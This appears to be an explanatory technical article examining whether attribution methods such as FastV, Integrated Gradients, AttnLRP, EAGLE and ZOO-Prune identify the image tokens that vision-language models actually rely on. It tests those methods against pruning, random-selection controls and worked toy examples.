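# Do attribution scores find the image tokens a model uses? Tests by pruning, ablation and counterfactual images

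## What does it mean for an image token to be important?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text. It converts the image into a sequence of vectors called image tokens, most of which correspond to one small patch of the image. A single image can produce hundreds or thousands of tokens. Attribution methods give each token a score that estimates how much it contributed to a chosen output. Researchers use these scores to explain answers and to save computation by discarding the lowest-scoring tokens. Both uses depend on the scores correctly ranking tokens by how much the model relies on them. This is hard to check, partly because "important" has several meanings, and a token can be important in one sense but not in another.

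### From image to answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model from 2023, is simple enough to follow from input to output. Suppose we give it a photo of a table where a fork partly covers a spoon and ask, "Is there a spoon in this image?"

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a photo is turned into vectors. The software crops the photo to a square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. A vision encoder then produces one vector for each patch. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, which was trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector at the fork's position may also carry information from elsewhere in the photo.

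A small connecting network then projects each vector into the language model's input space, which also holds the vectors for words. In LLaVA-1.5 this network has two layers, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found to work better than the single layer of the original LLaVA. The language model is Vicuna, with either 7 or 13 billion parameters. In the smaller version, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The language model takes one sequence as input, with the 576 image tokens before the tokens of the question.

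Attention moves information along this sequence. At each position, the model compares a query vector with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors from the same positions in proportion to those weights. Since the picture comes before the question and no position can draw on later ones, the image tokens inside the language model cannot depend on what the user asked. Only the question and answer positions can use the question's mention of a spoon to pick out the spoon in the picture.

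At the last position of the final layer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Most of the tests use log-probabilities, because the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a choice between two answers, the decision margin is the log-probability of one minus that of the other. The margin can change a lot while the answer stays the same.

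Newer models keep this general plan. *RI-Prune* (2026) describes the same chain of encoder, connector and language model in Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision.

### A score for every subset of tokens

Let N be the full set of image tokens and S any part of it. Write v(S) for the model's score for a chosen output when it keeps the question and the tokens in S and loses all the other image tokens:

v(S) = log p(chosen output | question, image tokens in S)

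Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods all summarize some function of this type. The methods differ in which behavior they explain, how they remove features, and how they summarize the results. Removal has to be defined, because a model can "lose" a token in several ways. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that blocking an image token's link to the text still lets other image tokens use it, whereas deleting it from the sequence makes it unavailable to all tokens.

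For 576 tokens there are 2^576 subsets, about 10^173, so nobody computes v in full. An attribution method squeezes it into 576 numbers. Three properties that people hope to find in those numbers are:

- Sufficiency. S is a sufficient set if v(S) stays close to v(N), so that the output survives on those tokens alone.
- Necessity. S is a necessary set if removing it, and keeping everything else, changes the output or sharply lowers its score.
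- Individual contribution. This is the change in v when one token joins or leaves a set, and its size depends on which other tokens are present.

Two papers give stricter definitions. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features necessary only if removing it brings the model's output close to its average output when it has none of the real input. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a set sufficient only if the prediction holds whatever values the remaining features take. An experiment that deletes the other tokens once, in one way, cannot show that a set is sufficient in this sense.

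*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy model that shows how much the three properties can differ. The model scores a film review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. One review contains both "nice" and "very good", so it scores 0.9. The first two columns of numbers below follow from the rule. The Shapley value averages a word's contribution over every order in which the words could be added.

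| Word | Score with this word alone | Drop when only this word goes | Shapley value | In the smallest sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.417 | yes |
| nice | 0.7 | 0 | 0.367 | no |
| very | 0 | 0.2 | 0.116 | yes |

"Nice" scores highest on its own, but deleting it changes nothing. The score of 0.9 depends on "very", even though that word scores 0 on its own. "Very" and "good" together are enough to produce 0.9, but removing both only lowers the score to 0.7, because "nice" alone gives 0.7. Bringing the score down to 0 requires removing "good" and "nice". No single ranking of the three words can express all of these facts, even though the model is only four lines of code. Image tokens raise the same problem whenever two patches carry the same information or work only in combination.

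Real models also show the split between sufficient and necessary regions. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) divided images into regions of pixels and searched for the regions that mattered most to a caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they restored regions in ranked order, the caption's probability averaged 0.698 with a search for sufficient regions and 0.618 with a search for necessary ones. When they deleted regions in ranked order, where a lower average is better, the search for necessary regions gave 0.461 and the search for sufficient regions gave 0.525. A search that combined the two goals did slightly better than either on both measures, so the goals are compatible here, but a method that pursues only one of them loses some performance.

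### Attention and objects

High attention doesn't necessarily make an image token important. An attention weight is a token's share of the mix that one position receives at one layer. The token's effect on the answer also depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies and on what later layers do with the result. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) reports that some image tokens that receive little attention from the text hold recognizable visual information, while some that receive a lot do not.

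Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compared attention with the regions that human annotators had marked as evidence for each question. Across LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, the deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports one case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to count the overlapping circles in an Audi logo altered to have five. The model attended strongly to all five in its final layer but answered "4".

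Liu, Chen and their coauthors conclude that the models perceive the evidence but underuse it. They may well be right, but attention maps cannot confirm it. The map could look the same whether the evidence tokens pushed toward the correct answer but were outweighed by a strong expectation from the text, or contributed almost nothing. Attention still helps locate useful regions, since accuracy rose in all four model families when the team highlighted the regions that the deep layers attended to.

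People also call a token important when it lies on the object they would point to. Naren Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested whether influential tokens lie on that object in *Where To Look?*. They corrupted an image, restored the clean activation of one vision-encoder token at a time, and measured what fraction of the lost score came back. Across 100 samples in CLIP, the correlation between this fraction and the token's overlap with the target object's bounding box was only 0.062. In six larger models, including LLaVA-1.5, the average correlations ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

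These figures may exaggerate the mismatch. The overlap measure divides the area that the patch and box share by the total area they cover, so a patch that lies wholly inside a box twenty times its size scores only 0.05. The paper's main example of an influential token with little overlap scores 0.049, so that token could lie entirely on the target. But several other highly ranked tokens had no overlap, so the result is still preliminary evidence that a token can be influential without lying on the target.

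### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relies on, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two strictly apart. They also argue against using human judgment in any test of faithfulness, because if people already knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation. They object to using human-provided correct labels as well, because an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong.

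Judging an attribution method by whether its heat map lands on the right object is risky. Chen and colleagues compared two existing methods on single words in captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The highest score fell inside the object's bounding box 67% of the time for IGOS++, which uses gradients, and 54% of the time for TAM, which uses activation maps. But TAM did better when the researchers restored or deleted the top-ranked regions and tracked the word's probability.

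Removal tests do not measure faithfulness directly either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so every evaluation uses a proxy with its own assumptions. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests that erase highly ranked inputs assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse this assumption, and the review model above violates it. They also do not expect any explanation method to be faithful everywhere, and propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

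### Choosing the target

To compute any of these quantities, we must first choose which model output v(S) measures. The three common choices can give opposite signs for the same token.

In the fork and spoon example, with invented numbers, the model wrongly answers "No" with probability 0.7, leaving 0.3 for "Yes". Without the spoon's tokens, the split would be 0.95 to 0.05. The tokens help a great deal if the target is the correct answer, since they multiply its probability by six, but if the target is the model's own answer, they lower its probability from 0.95 to 0.7. A test that records only whether the answer is right would show no effect, because the model says "No" both times. The spoon's tokens shift the decision margin between "Yes" and "No" by 2.1 in favor of "Yes".

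Chen and colleagues found a real case much like this one, in which InternVL3.5 failed to recognize a spoon partly hidden by a fork. When the model answers wrongly, their method computes the attribution for the correct answer to find the regions that make the model less likely to give it. Here it found the head of the fork, and once the researchers removed that region, the model identified the spoon. An attribution for the correct answer can therefore diagnose an error, but explaining why the model said "No" requires an attribution for "No".

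The third choice is a whole generated response. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models that write out their reasoning before answering. They feed the original response back in unchanged and record how likely each of its tokens is after part of the input is removed. This avoids comparing differently worded answers, but it averages over many words that depend little on the image. Chen and colleagues therefore also report results for "sensitive" tokens only, meaning those whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the entire image is masked. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions, deleting regions in their method's order gave an average probability of 0.460 over all tokens and 0.299 over the sensitive ones.

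Targeting only the final answer can understate an image token's importance when the model reasons in text first, because the token may influence the answer through the generated words. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". A score that counted only direct influence on the answer ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Adding up every path through the intermediate words moved it to 2nd.

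### Three kinds of test

Once a target is fixed, researchers can test a ranking in three ways. Pruning removes the low-ranked tokens so that the model runs on a shorter sequence. If this preserves the output, that supports the claim that the remaining tokens are sufficient. Ablation removes or overwrites chosen tokens and measures the effect. It can support the claim that those tokens are necessary, provided that doing the same to an equal number of random tokens does less damage. A counterfactual image is edited to differ from the original in one relevant respect, such as a missing spoon. If the answer changes, that supports the claim that the output depends on that feature of the scene, whichever tokens carry it.

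## How do attribution methods score image tokens?

Attribution methods rank image tokens using attention weights, gradients, or small experiments on the model's input. Pruning, ablation and edited images can test a ranking only after one of these methods has produced it. Some methods need the model's answer before they can score tokens, while others finish scoring before the model begins to answer.

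### Attention

The cheapest score is the amount of attention a token receives. FastV, an early and much-copied pruning method, ranks tokens this way. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, run the language model normally up to layer K, rank the image tokens there, and discard the lowest R percent for all later layers. Each layer runs several attention calculations, or heads, in parallel. If A(j, i) is the weight that position j gives to token i, averaged over the heads, the score is

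s(i) = average of A(j, i) over the other positions j

These "other positions" include image tokens as well as words. Other versions, such as the one in *Task-Related Token Compression in Multi-Modal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective* (Lei, Gu and colleagues, 2025), count only attention from the user's instruction. The choice matters because attention between image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 is the same whatever the user asks, and it can dominate the average when there are hundreds of image tokens and the question is short.

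The model computes these weights anyway, so ranking the tokens adds almost no computation. Pruning saves computation in the later layers. A layer with n tokens, vectors of size d and a feed-forward network of size m needs about 4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm operations, so halving n cuts the operations by more than half. With K = 2 and R = 50, LLaVA-1.5-13B used 55% of the original computation and its average over four benchmarks stayed at 73.6.

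The FastV ranking picks out the tokens the model uses only if a token's share of attention at layer K tracks its total effect on the answer. It may not, because attention weights leave out the value vectors, as noted earlier, and because some tokens, called attention sinks, draw attention without contributing much content. In the deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the FastV team found that 85% of the attention went to the system prompt, a fixed text before the image that has little to do with what the image shows.

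Timing inside the model is a further problem. The team suggests that the first layers gather image information into a few "anchor" tokens outside the image. If so, the model may have already used a token by the time FastV discards it. A low score at layer K would then mean only that the model no longer needs the token.

The rule also transfers poorly to newer models. When Lei and colleagues used FastV to keep half the image tokens, LLaVA-OneVision retained 56.0% of its full performance over seven benchmarks and Qwen2-VL retained 71.0%. Three other methods retained about 95% or more in the same comparison.

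Attention inside the vision encoder gives a score even earlier. CLIP's encoder adds a summary token to the patches, and training makes this token's final vector represent the whole picture. The attention weight from the summary token to each patch in a late layer can serve as that patch's score. This also takes little compute, but it works only if the patches that help summarize a picture are also the ones needed to answer a particular question. LLaVA-1.5's language model receives only the 576 patch vectors, not the summary token.

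Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *ZOO-Prune* that attention-based methods often keep background tokens and several tokens with overlapping content. In one example from the paper's supplement, VisionZip, which ranks tokens by encoder attention, kept much of a high-contrast kitchen background and lost the bench in the foreground, at every pruning level shown.

### Attention weighted by gradients

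Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine attention from all layers and weight it by its effect on a chosen output. The weighting uses gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to some quantity is the rate at which the output changes when that quantity changes slightly. At each layer, the method computes

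Ā = mean over heads of (A × ∇A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

∇A is the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights. In the first line, the multiplication is entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. The entry R(j, i) measures how much of token i has reached position j. R starts as the identity matrix because each position at first holds only its own token. On the right side of the update, R is what each position already holds, and ĀR is what it receives from other positions, including anything they absorbed in earlier layers.

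Take a sequence of two image tokens and one final text position, with invented numbers. At the last layer only the final position can affect the output, so only its row of Ā can contain anything other than zeros. Two heads give:

| At the final position | Image token 1 | Image token 2 | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradient | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Head 1, positive part of the product | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
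| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Head 2, gradient | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Head 2, positive part of the product | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mean, which is the last row of Ā | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose that in an earlier layer image token 2 absorbed some of image token 1, so that R has a 0.5 in its second row. The update is then:

```
  R before         Ā                  R + ĀR
  1    0   0       0     0    0       1     0    0
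  0.5  1   0       0     0    0       0.5   1    0
  0    0   1       0.05  0.2  0       0.15  0.2  1
```

The last row contains the scores, 0.15 for image token 1 and 0.2 for image token 2. Average attention would score both at 0.4. Two thirds of image token 1's score (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10) comes through image token 2.

The example also shows that dropping negative entries can give a positive score to a token that lowers the output. The product for image token 1 was −0.3 in head 1 and 0.1 in head 2, so its average direct effect was −0.1, but the method drops the −0.3 and gives the token a positive score. Such a token can rank near the top of a list of tokens that supposedly support the model's answer.

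Chefer and her coauthors tested the method on VisualBERT and LXMERT, two early models that choose an answer instead of writing one. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after they removed over 80% of its image tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked. Chefer and her coauthors point out that accuracy never falls to zero in this test because the models can often guess the answer from the question alone.

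For models that write text, Lei and colleagues compute R separately for each generated token, take its last row and average the results. This requires a backward pass for every generated token. It also requires the full attention maps of every layer, which fast attention software avoids storing. They limited each image or video to roughly 1,500 tokens so that the computation would fit in memory.

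The gradients seem to help. When the team kept half the visual tokens in Qwen2-VL, ranking them with gradients preserved 99.3% of performance across six image and video benchmarks, and the same procedure with a plain average over heads preserved 96.3%. This gap is fairly small, so most of the benefit in this test did not depend on the gradients.

This method ranks tokens correctly only if small changes in attention predict what happens when a token is removed, and if multiplying the layers' matrices describes how the model combines information. The first assumption can fail because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes, and a model's output may barely change near the actual input even though a large change would affect it.

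### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients addresses this flatness by measuring the gradient at many points between the real input and a baseline that stands for missing information. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterward. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives x no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. Their method gives coordinate i of the input x, relative to the baseline x′, the score

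IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1. To score an image token, we can apply the formula to each number in its vector and add the results.

The exact scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property the paper calls completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and the team found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the total within 5% of F(x) − F(x′). A very nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each calculation requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method uses far more compute than a single gradient.

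Completeness fixes the total credit but not each token's share. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which have values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley value gives each input half. The output needs both inputs to be above zero, but only the smaller one limits it. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

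The baseline matters just as much, because the factor x_i − x′_i gives a score of zero to anything equal to it. With a black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a black cat score zero. The team recommends black images for object recognition and all-zero vectors for text, but acknowledges that an all-zero vector is not a valid text input. According to *IG2* (2024), there is still no consensus on the best baseline. For image tokens, one could use zeros, an average token or the tokens of a blank image, and the scores would mean something different with each.

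For the top-ranked tokens to be the ones the model uses, the baseline must represent the absence of information and the model must behave sensibly along the whole path from the baseline to the image tokens. But the vector halfway between an image token and a vector of zeros may not correspond to any picture.

Sundararajan and his coauthors justified their method with axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model and from side effects of altering the input.

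### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's logit and works backward, dividing each unit's relevance among the inputs that produced it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle behind it: in every layer, the contributions add up to the logit. For a linear layer, the usual rule is

R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε) ] × R_j

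where z_ij is what input i adds to unit j. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. If they add 3 and −2, they receive 6 and −4, so near-cancellation can produce very large scores. The small constant ε limits this, but the totals then match only approximately. At an activation function, which transforms each number separately, the relevance passes through unchanged.

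AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules suited to attention and normalization. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related version that fits in one line:

R(x) = x × (modified gradient of the output with respect to x)

The modified gradient comes from a backward pass that uses different local rules at certain layers. One pass scores every input for a given target, so the method takes much less compute than Integrated Gradients. It also covers the feed-forward parts of the network, which some earlier versions for transformers left out.

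AttnLRP's weak point is its choice of rules for dividing relevance. Attention multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and the credit for their product can be divided in more than one way. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input. Removing inputs would affect those two networks identically, so at least one set of scores must measure that effect incorrectly. AttnLRP therefore finds the tokens the model uses only if its rules produce scores that match the effect of removing each token.

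Some evidence suggests that attribution methods come fairly close to finding the image tokens a model uses. On images from the MMStar benchmark, Yuan and colleagues compared AttnLRP with attention rollout, which combines attention across layers without gradients. When they restored image tokens in ranked order, the likelihood of Qwen3-VL-8B's original response averaged 0.563 for AttnLRP and 0.539 for rollout. When they deleted tokens in that order, where lower is better, it averaged 0.384 for AttnLRP and 0.439 for rollout. AttnLRP therefore did better on both measures, though the team's own method, VTRACE, outperformed it.

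### Searching for regions that matter

Instead of inferring the effect of removal from internal quantities, EAGLE measures it. This is the method that Chen, Guo and colleagues used to find the fork hiding a spoon. It divides the picture into regions of similar pixels and looks for an order in which adding regions quickly maximizes

F(S) = Σ p(target token | only S visible) + Σ [1 − p(target token | S hidden)]

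The sums run over the chosen output tokens. The first part is higher for regions that are enough on their own to produce those tokens, and the second is higher for regions whose removal makes the tokens less likely. Checking every possible order of regions is impractical, so a greedy search adds the region that raises F the most at each step.

EAGLE needs ½N² + ½N evaluations to rank N regions, or 2,080 for the 64 regions in the main experiments. Ranking 576 tokens one by one would take 166,176. To explain a caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE took about 436 seconds and 18 GB of memory, compared with 63 seconds and 97 GB for the gradient-based method IGOS++. EAGLE uses only the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

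A greedy search can still give a misleading order. The toy model from earlier scores a film review 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good" and 0 otherwise. With "good", "nice" and "very" as the regions, F is 0.9 for "good", 0.8 for "nice" and 0.3 for "very", so the search picks "good" first. Adding "nice" then raises F to 1.7, while adding "very" raises it only to 1.2, so "nice" comes second and "very" last. The top two words are therefore the necessary pair but not the sufficient pair, which is "very good".

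EAGLE's ranking is right to the extent that its greedy steps don't miss important combinations of regions and the model processes a partly hidden image much as it does the whole one. EAGLE also ranks regions rather than individual tokens. With 64 regions in LLaVA-1.5, a region covers about nine patches on average, and hiding its pixels also changes tokens elsewhere, through the encoder.

Chen, Guo and their coauthors evaluate EAGLE by restoring and deleting regions, which is very close to what its search optimizes. EAGLE's lead over other methods on those measures is therefore less surprising.

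### Sensitivity without gradients

ZOO-Prune also perturbs the model, but only the small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. Kim and colleagues wanted a measure of each token's influence that avoids backpropagation and does not require the answer. Their method adds a small random vector to an encoder output x_i, subtracts the same vector from it, and compares what the connecting network M produces:

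S(i) = average over directions u of ‖M(x_i + hu) − M(x_i − hu)‖ / 2h

By default it uses 64 random directions of length 1 and a step size h of 0.01. For small h, this approximates the average size of M's response to a tiny change in the token. The calculation adds about 0.3% to the compute needed to process the prompt in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

Kim and his coauthors describe sensitive tokens as having more influence on the model's output, but the formula includes neither the question nor the language model. If M were a single linear layer, as in the original LLaVA, M(x_i + hu) − M(x_i − hu) would be the same for every token, so all tokens would tie. In LLaVA-1.5, the whole ranking comes from the nonlinear step between the connector's two layers. The score identifies the tokens that matter only if tokens whose perturbation strongly changes the connector's output also strongly affect the answer, and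 the formula gives no particular reason to expect that.

The direct evidence for the score compares token rankings at two stages before the language model, the encoder and the connector. The team filtered out low-sensitivity tokens and tested 50 examples from each of two benchmarks. Rankings computed at the connector had average rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.49 with those computed at the encoder, so the two stages partly agree.

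ZOO-Prune's pruning results are good, but sensitivity explains only part of them. The method chooses tokens one at a time, scoring each by its normalized sensitivity multiplied by its dissimilarity to the tokens already chosen. In the tests in *ZOO-Prune*'s supplement, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 95.5% of its performance with 64 of 576 tokens left, compared with 94.8% with DivPrune, which selects for diversity alone. Changing where sensitivity was computed also made little difference. When LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept 640 of 2,880 tokens, using any tested encoder layer from the third onward gave results within one percentage point of using the connector.

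### Explaining an answer and predicting what it will need

Methods that use gradients, relevance or a search need a target output. Even the model's own answer is available only after the model has processed the full image. A pruning method has to choose its tokens before then to save any computation on the initial pass.

| Method | Uses the question? | Needs a target output? | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
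| Summary-token attention | no | no | almost none |
| ZOO-Prune | no | no | small perturbations of the connector |
| FastV | partly | no | almost none, but the first K layers process every token |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | yes | yes | one backward pass per generated token |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | usually 20–300 forward and backward passes |
| AttnLRP | yes | yes | one backward pass per target |
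| EAGLE | yes | yes | 2,080 evaluations for 64 regions |

Scores that ignore the question can't show which image tokens matter for that question. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a bar chart shows fueling costs for three vehicles. When the user asks for the highest cost, nearly all the relevance falls on the column for the Ford F150. When the user asks for the average without the Ford, the relevance moves mainly to the other two columns. Summary-token attention and ZOO-Prune's sensitivity would be identical for both questions, so a method that relies on them has to keep all three columns to be able to answer either one.

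FastV does take the question into account. It ranks image tokens while the model is processing the prompt, but part of the argument for it comes from a later stage, when the model is generating its response. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that the image as a whole receives little attention at that stage. This may justify discarding many tokens, but it does not show that attention at layer 2 identifies which ones to keep.

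Lei and his coauthors make the same step from explanation to prediction more openly. They first prune with relevance maps computed from the full model's own answer, which is a reasonable test of the maps but uses information that no practical pruning method would have. They then train a small network to predict the maps from first-layer attention. On the same six benchmarks, Qwen2-VL kept 99.3% of its performance with half the tokens chosen by the real maps and 96.9% with the predicted ones. With a quarter of the tokens, the figures were 97.6% and 91.7%. The gap is wider when fewer tokens are kept and the choice of tokens matters more, so results with the real maps overstate how well a pruning method based on them will work.

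## Does good accuracy after pruning show that the kept tokens were the important ones?

Suppose a vision-language model keeps only the quarter of its image tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and still answers almost as many questions correctly as before. This would show that the method found the tokens the model uses if keeping most other sets of the same size gave much lower accuracy. But if a random quarter does about as well, the result mainly shows that the questions don't require many image tokens.

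### The case for yes

Lei and colleagues ran a very direct version of this test. They ranked the image tokens by their relevance to the answer that a model gave with the full image, then asked the question again with only the top-ranked tokens. The other tokens never enter the language model on the second run, so it cannot absorb their content before they disappear, as it can with FastV. The pruned models kept nearly all of their performance:

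| Model | Images, half the tokens | Images, a quarter | Video, half | Video, a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98.1% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.5% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| VILA1.5-8B | 98.4% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 100.7% |

Each figure is the pruned model's score as a percentage of its full score, averaged over three benchmarks. The team concluded that the relevance maps "faithfully capture the visual information essential for the MLLM to answer the question". (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model.)

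The plain average over heads, a cruder ranking, trailed the gradient-weighted ranking in Qwen2-VL. It also trailed in the other two models with half the tokens kept, by 1.5 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision and 2.2 in VILA1.5. This gives some support to the test, because we would expect such gaps if gradients improve the ranking and better rankings lead to higher accuracy after pruning. But the gaps are small, so a method can do well on this test without being the best available explanation.

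The learned predictor of these maps gives more mixed results. The team trained it on roughly 10,000 examples per model and discarded every example the model had answered wrongly, assuming that correct answers come with better maps. This filtering is sensible for pruning, but it makes the test of explanations one-sided.

When the predictor kept half the tokens, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL both preserved 97.4% of their performance over seven image benchmarks. When it kept a quarter, they preserved 92.1% and 92.9%, respectively. The appendix adds benchmarks with dense text, where the losses are much larger, so whether a token budget is enough depends on the task. With a quarter of the tokens, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 93.1 to 72.1 on questions about scanned documents and from 92.7 to 70.9 on questions about charts, but only from 85.7 to 84.3 on school science questions.

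Accuracy is also a loose measure of whether a model behaves as it did before pruning. VILA1.5 scored slightly higher on video with a quarter of its tokens than with all of them, so some of its answers must have changed. A test of faithfulness should count those changes as failures, even though they raised accuracy overall, because the kept tokens did not reproduce the original answers.

The bigger problem is the lack of a control. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports results for random tokens, pooled tokens or the relevance ranking in reverse. Lei and colleagues do compare their predictor with other pruning methods, but its large lead over FastV depends partly on the layer at which FastV prunes. In one appendix test, LLaVA-OneVision kept a quarter of its tokens on MMStar, a general multiple-choice benchmark. FastV preserved 66.3% of performance when it pruned at layer 2 and 83.9% at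 layer 4, while the learned predictor preserved 84.8%.

### Random, pooled and reversed selections

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the missing controls on other pruning methods in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They averaged results over eight benchmarks. The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, so these are early results. "Random" keeps randomly chosen tokens. "Pooling" combines neighboring tokens at the language model's second layer. "Reversed FastV" keeps the tokens with the least attention, and "windowed FastV" divides the image into small windows and keeps the most-attended tokens in each. SparseVLM prunes in several layers, guided by attention from the text.

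| Selection | 144 of 576 tokens | 64 of 576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Windowed FastV | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Reversed FastV | 70.8% | 61.8% |

Retaining 89.8% of performance with a quarter of the tokens doesn't show that FastV found the important ones, because choosing tokens at random lost half as much performance. With 64 tokens, random selection again lost half as much as FastV.

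The averages hide differences between tasks. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photos, FastV scored 53.6 with 144 tokens and random selection scored 51.7. Writing often covers only a few patches, so random selection can easily miss it. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, the full model scored 50.0, random selection with 144 tokens scored 51.9, and even reversed FastV with 64 tokens scored 48.4. Since the reversed ranking scored only 1.6 points below the full model, VizWiz can hardly be used to distinguish a good ranking from a bad one, but it still counts toward each method's average.

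Text guidance does help on some tasks. In Visual Haystack, a model must use a phrase to find the right photo among several and then decide whether another object appears in it. With only the right photo as input and 77.8% of that photo's tokens pruned, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 81.3 with SparseVLM, 76.3 with FastV and 75.2 with random selection, compared with 86.5 unpruned. SparseVLM clearly beat random selection here, although it scored lower on the eight-benchmark average. FastV's lead over random selection is smaller than the uncertainty of about 1.3 points on each score.

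### How a ranking can beat its reverse and lose to chance

FastV beats its reverse by 19 points but still loses to random selection. If high attention marks useful tokens, we would expect selecting by attention to beat selecting at random.

Much of the answer depends on where the kept tokens are in the image. Wen and colleagues found that, across 8,910 questions, FastV strongly favored tokens late in the sequence, which come from the bottom of the image. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) found the same in *Feather the Throttle*, using a model that combines a SigLIP vision encoder with Llama 2 7B. When FastV kept a quarter of the tokens after layer 3, the kept tokens were on average 80.7% of the way down the image.

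Endo and colleagues trace this to rotary position encoding, a common way of marking each token's position in the sequence, which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. FastV ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from the last token of the prompt. The image tokens are ordered row by row from the top, so the bottom row is nearest to that token and gets more attention whatever it shows.

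A made-up example shows how such a ranking can contain real information and still do badly. Take an image of 24 tokens in three rows of eight. In each row, four tokens show the same object and four are blank. Any one of the four object tokens is enough to answer a question about that row. A token's attention score is 0 in the top row, 2 in the middle row and 4 in the bottom row, plus 1 if it shows an object. We keep the four tokens with the highest scores and ask one question about each row.

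- The four highest-scoring tokens all show the object in the bottom row, so the model can answer one question of the three.
- The four lowest-scoring tokens are the blanks in the top row, so it can answer none.
- Four random tokens miss a given row's object only if they all come from the other 20 tokens, which happens in 4,845 of the 10,626 possible selections. The model can therefore answer 54% of the questions on average.

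Within every row, the scores correctly rank the object tokens above the blanks, so keeping the highest-ranked tokens works better than keeping the lowest-ranked ones. But the top four tokens are copies of each other, while four random tokens usually come from different parts of the image. Random selection does well because it covers the image fairly evenly and neighboring patches often carry similar information.

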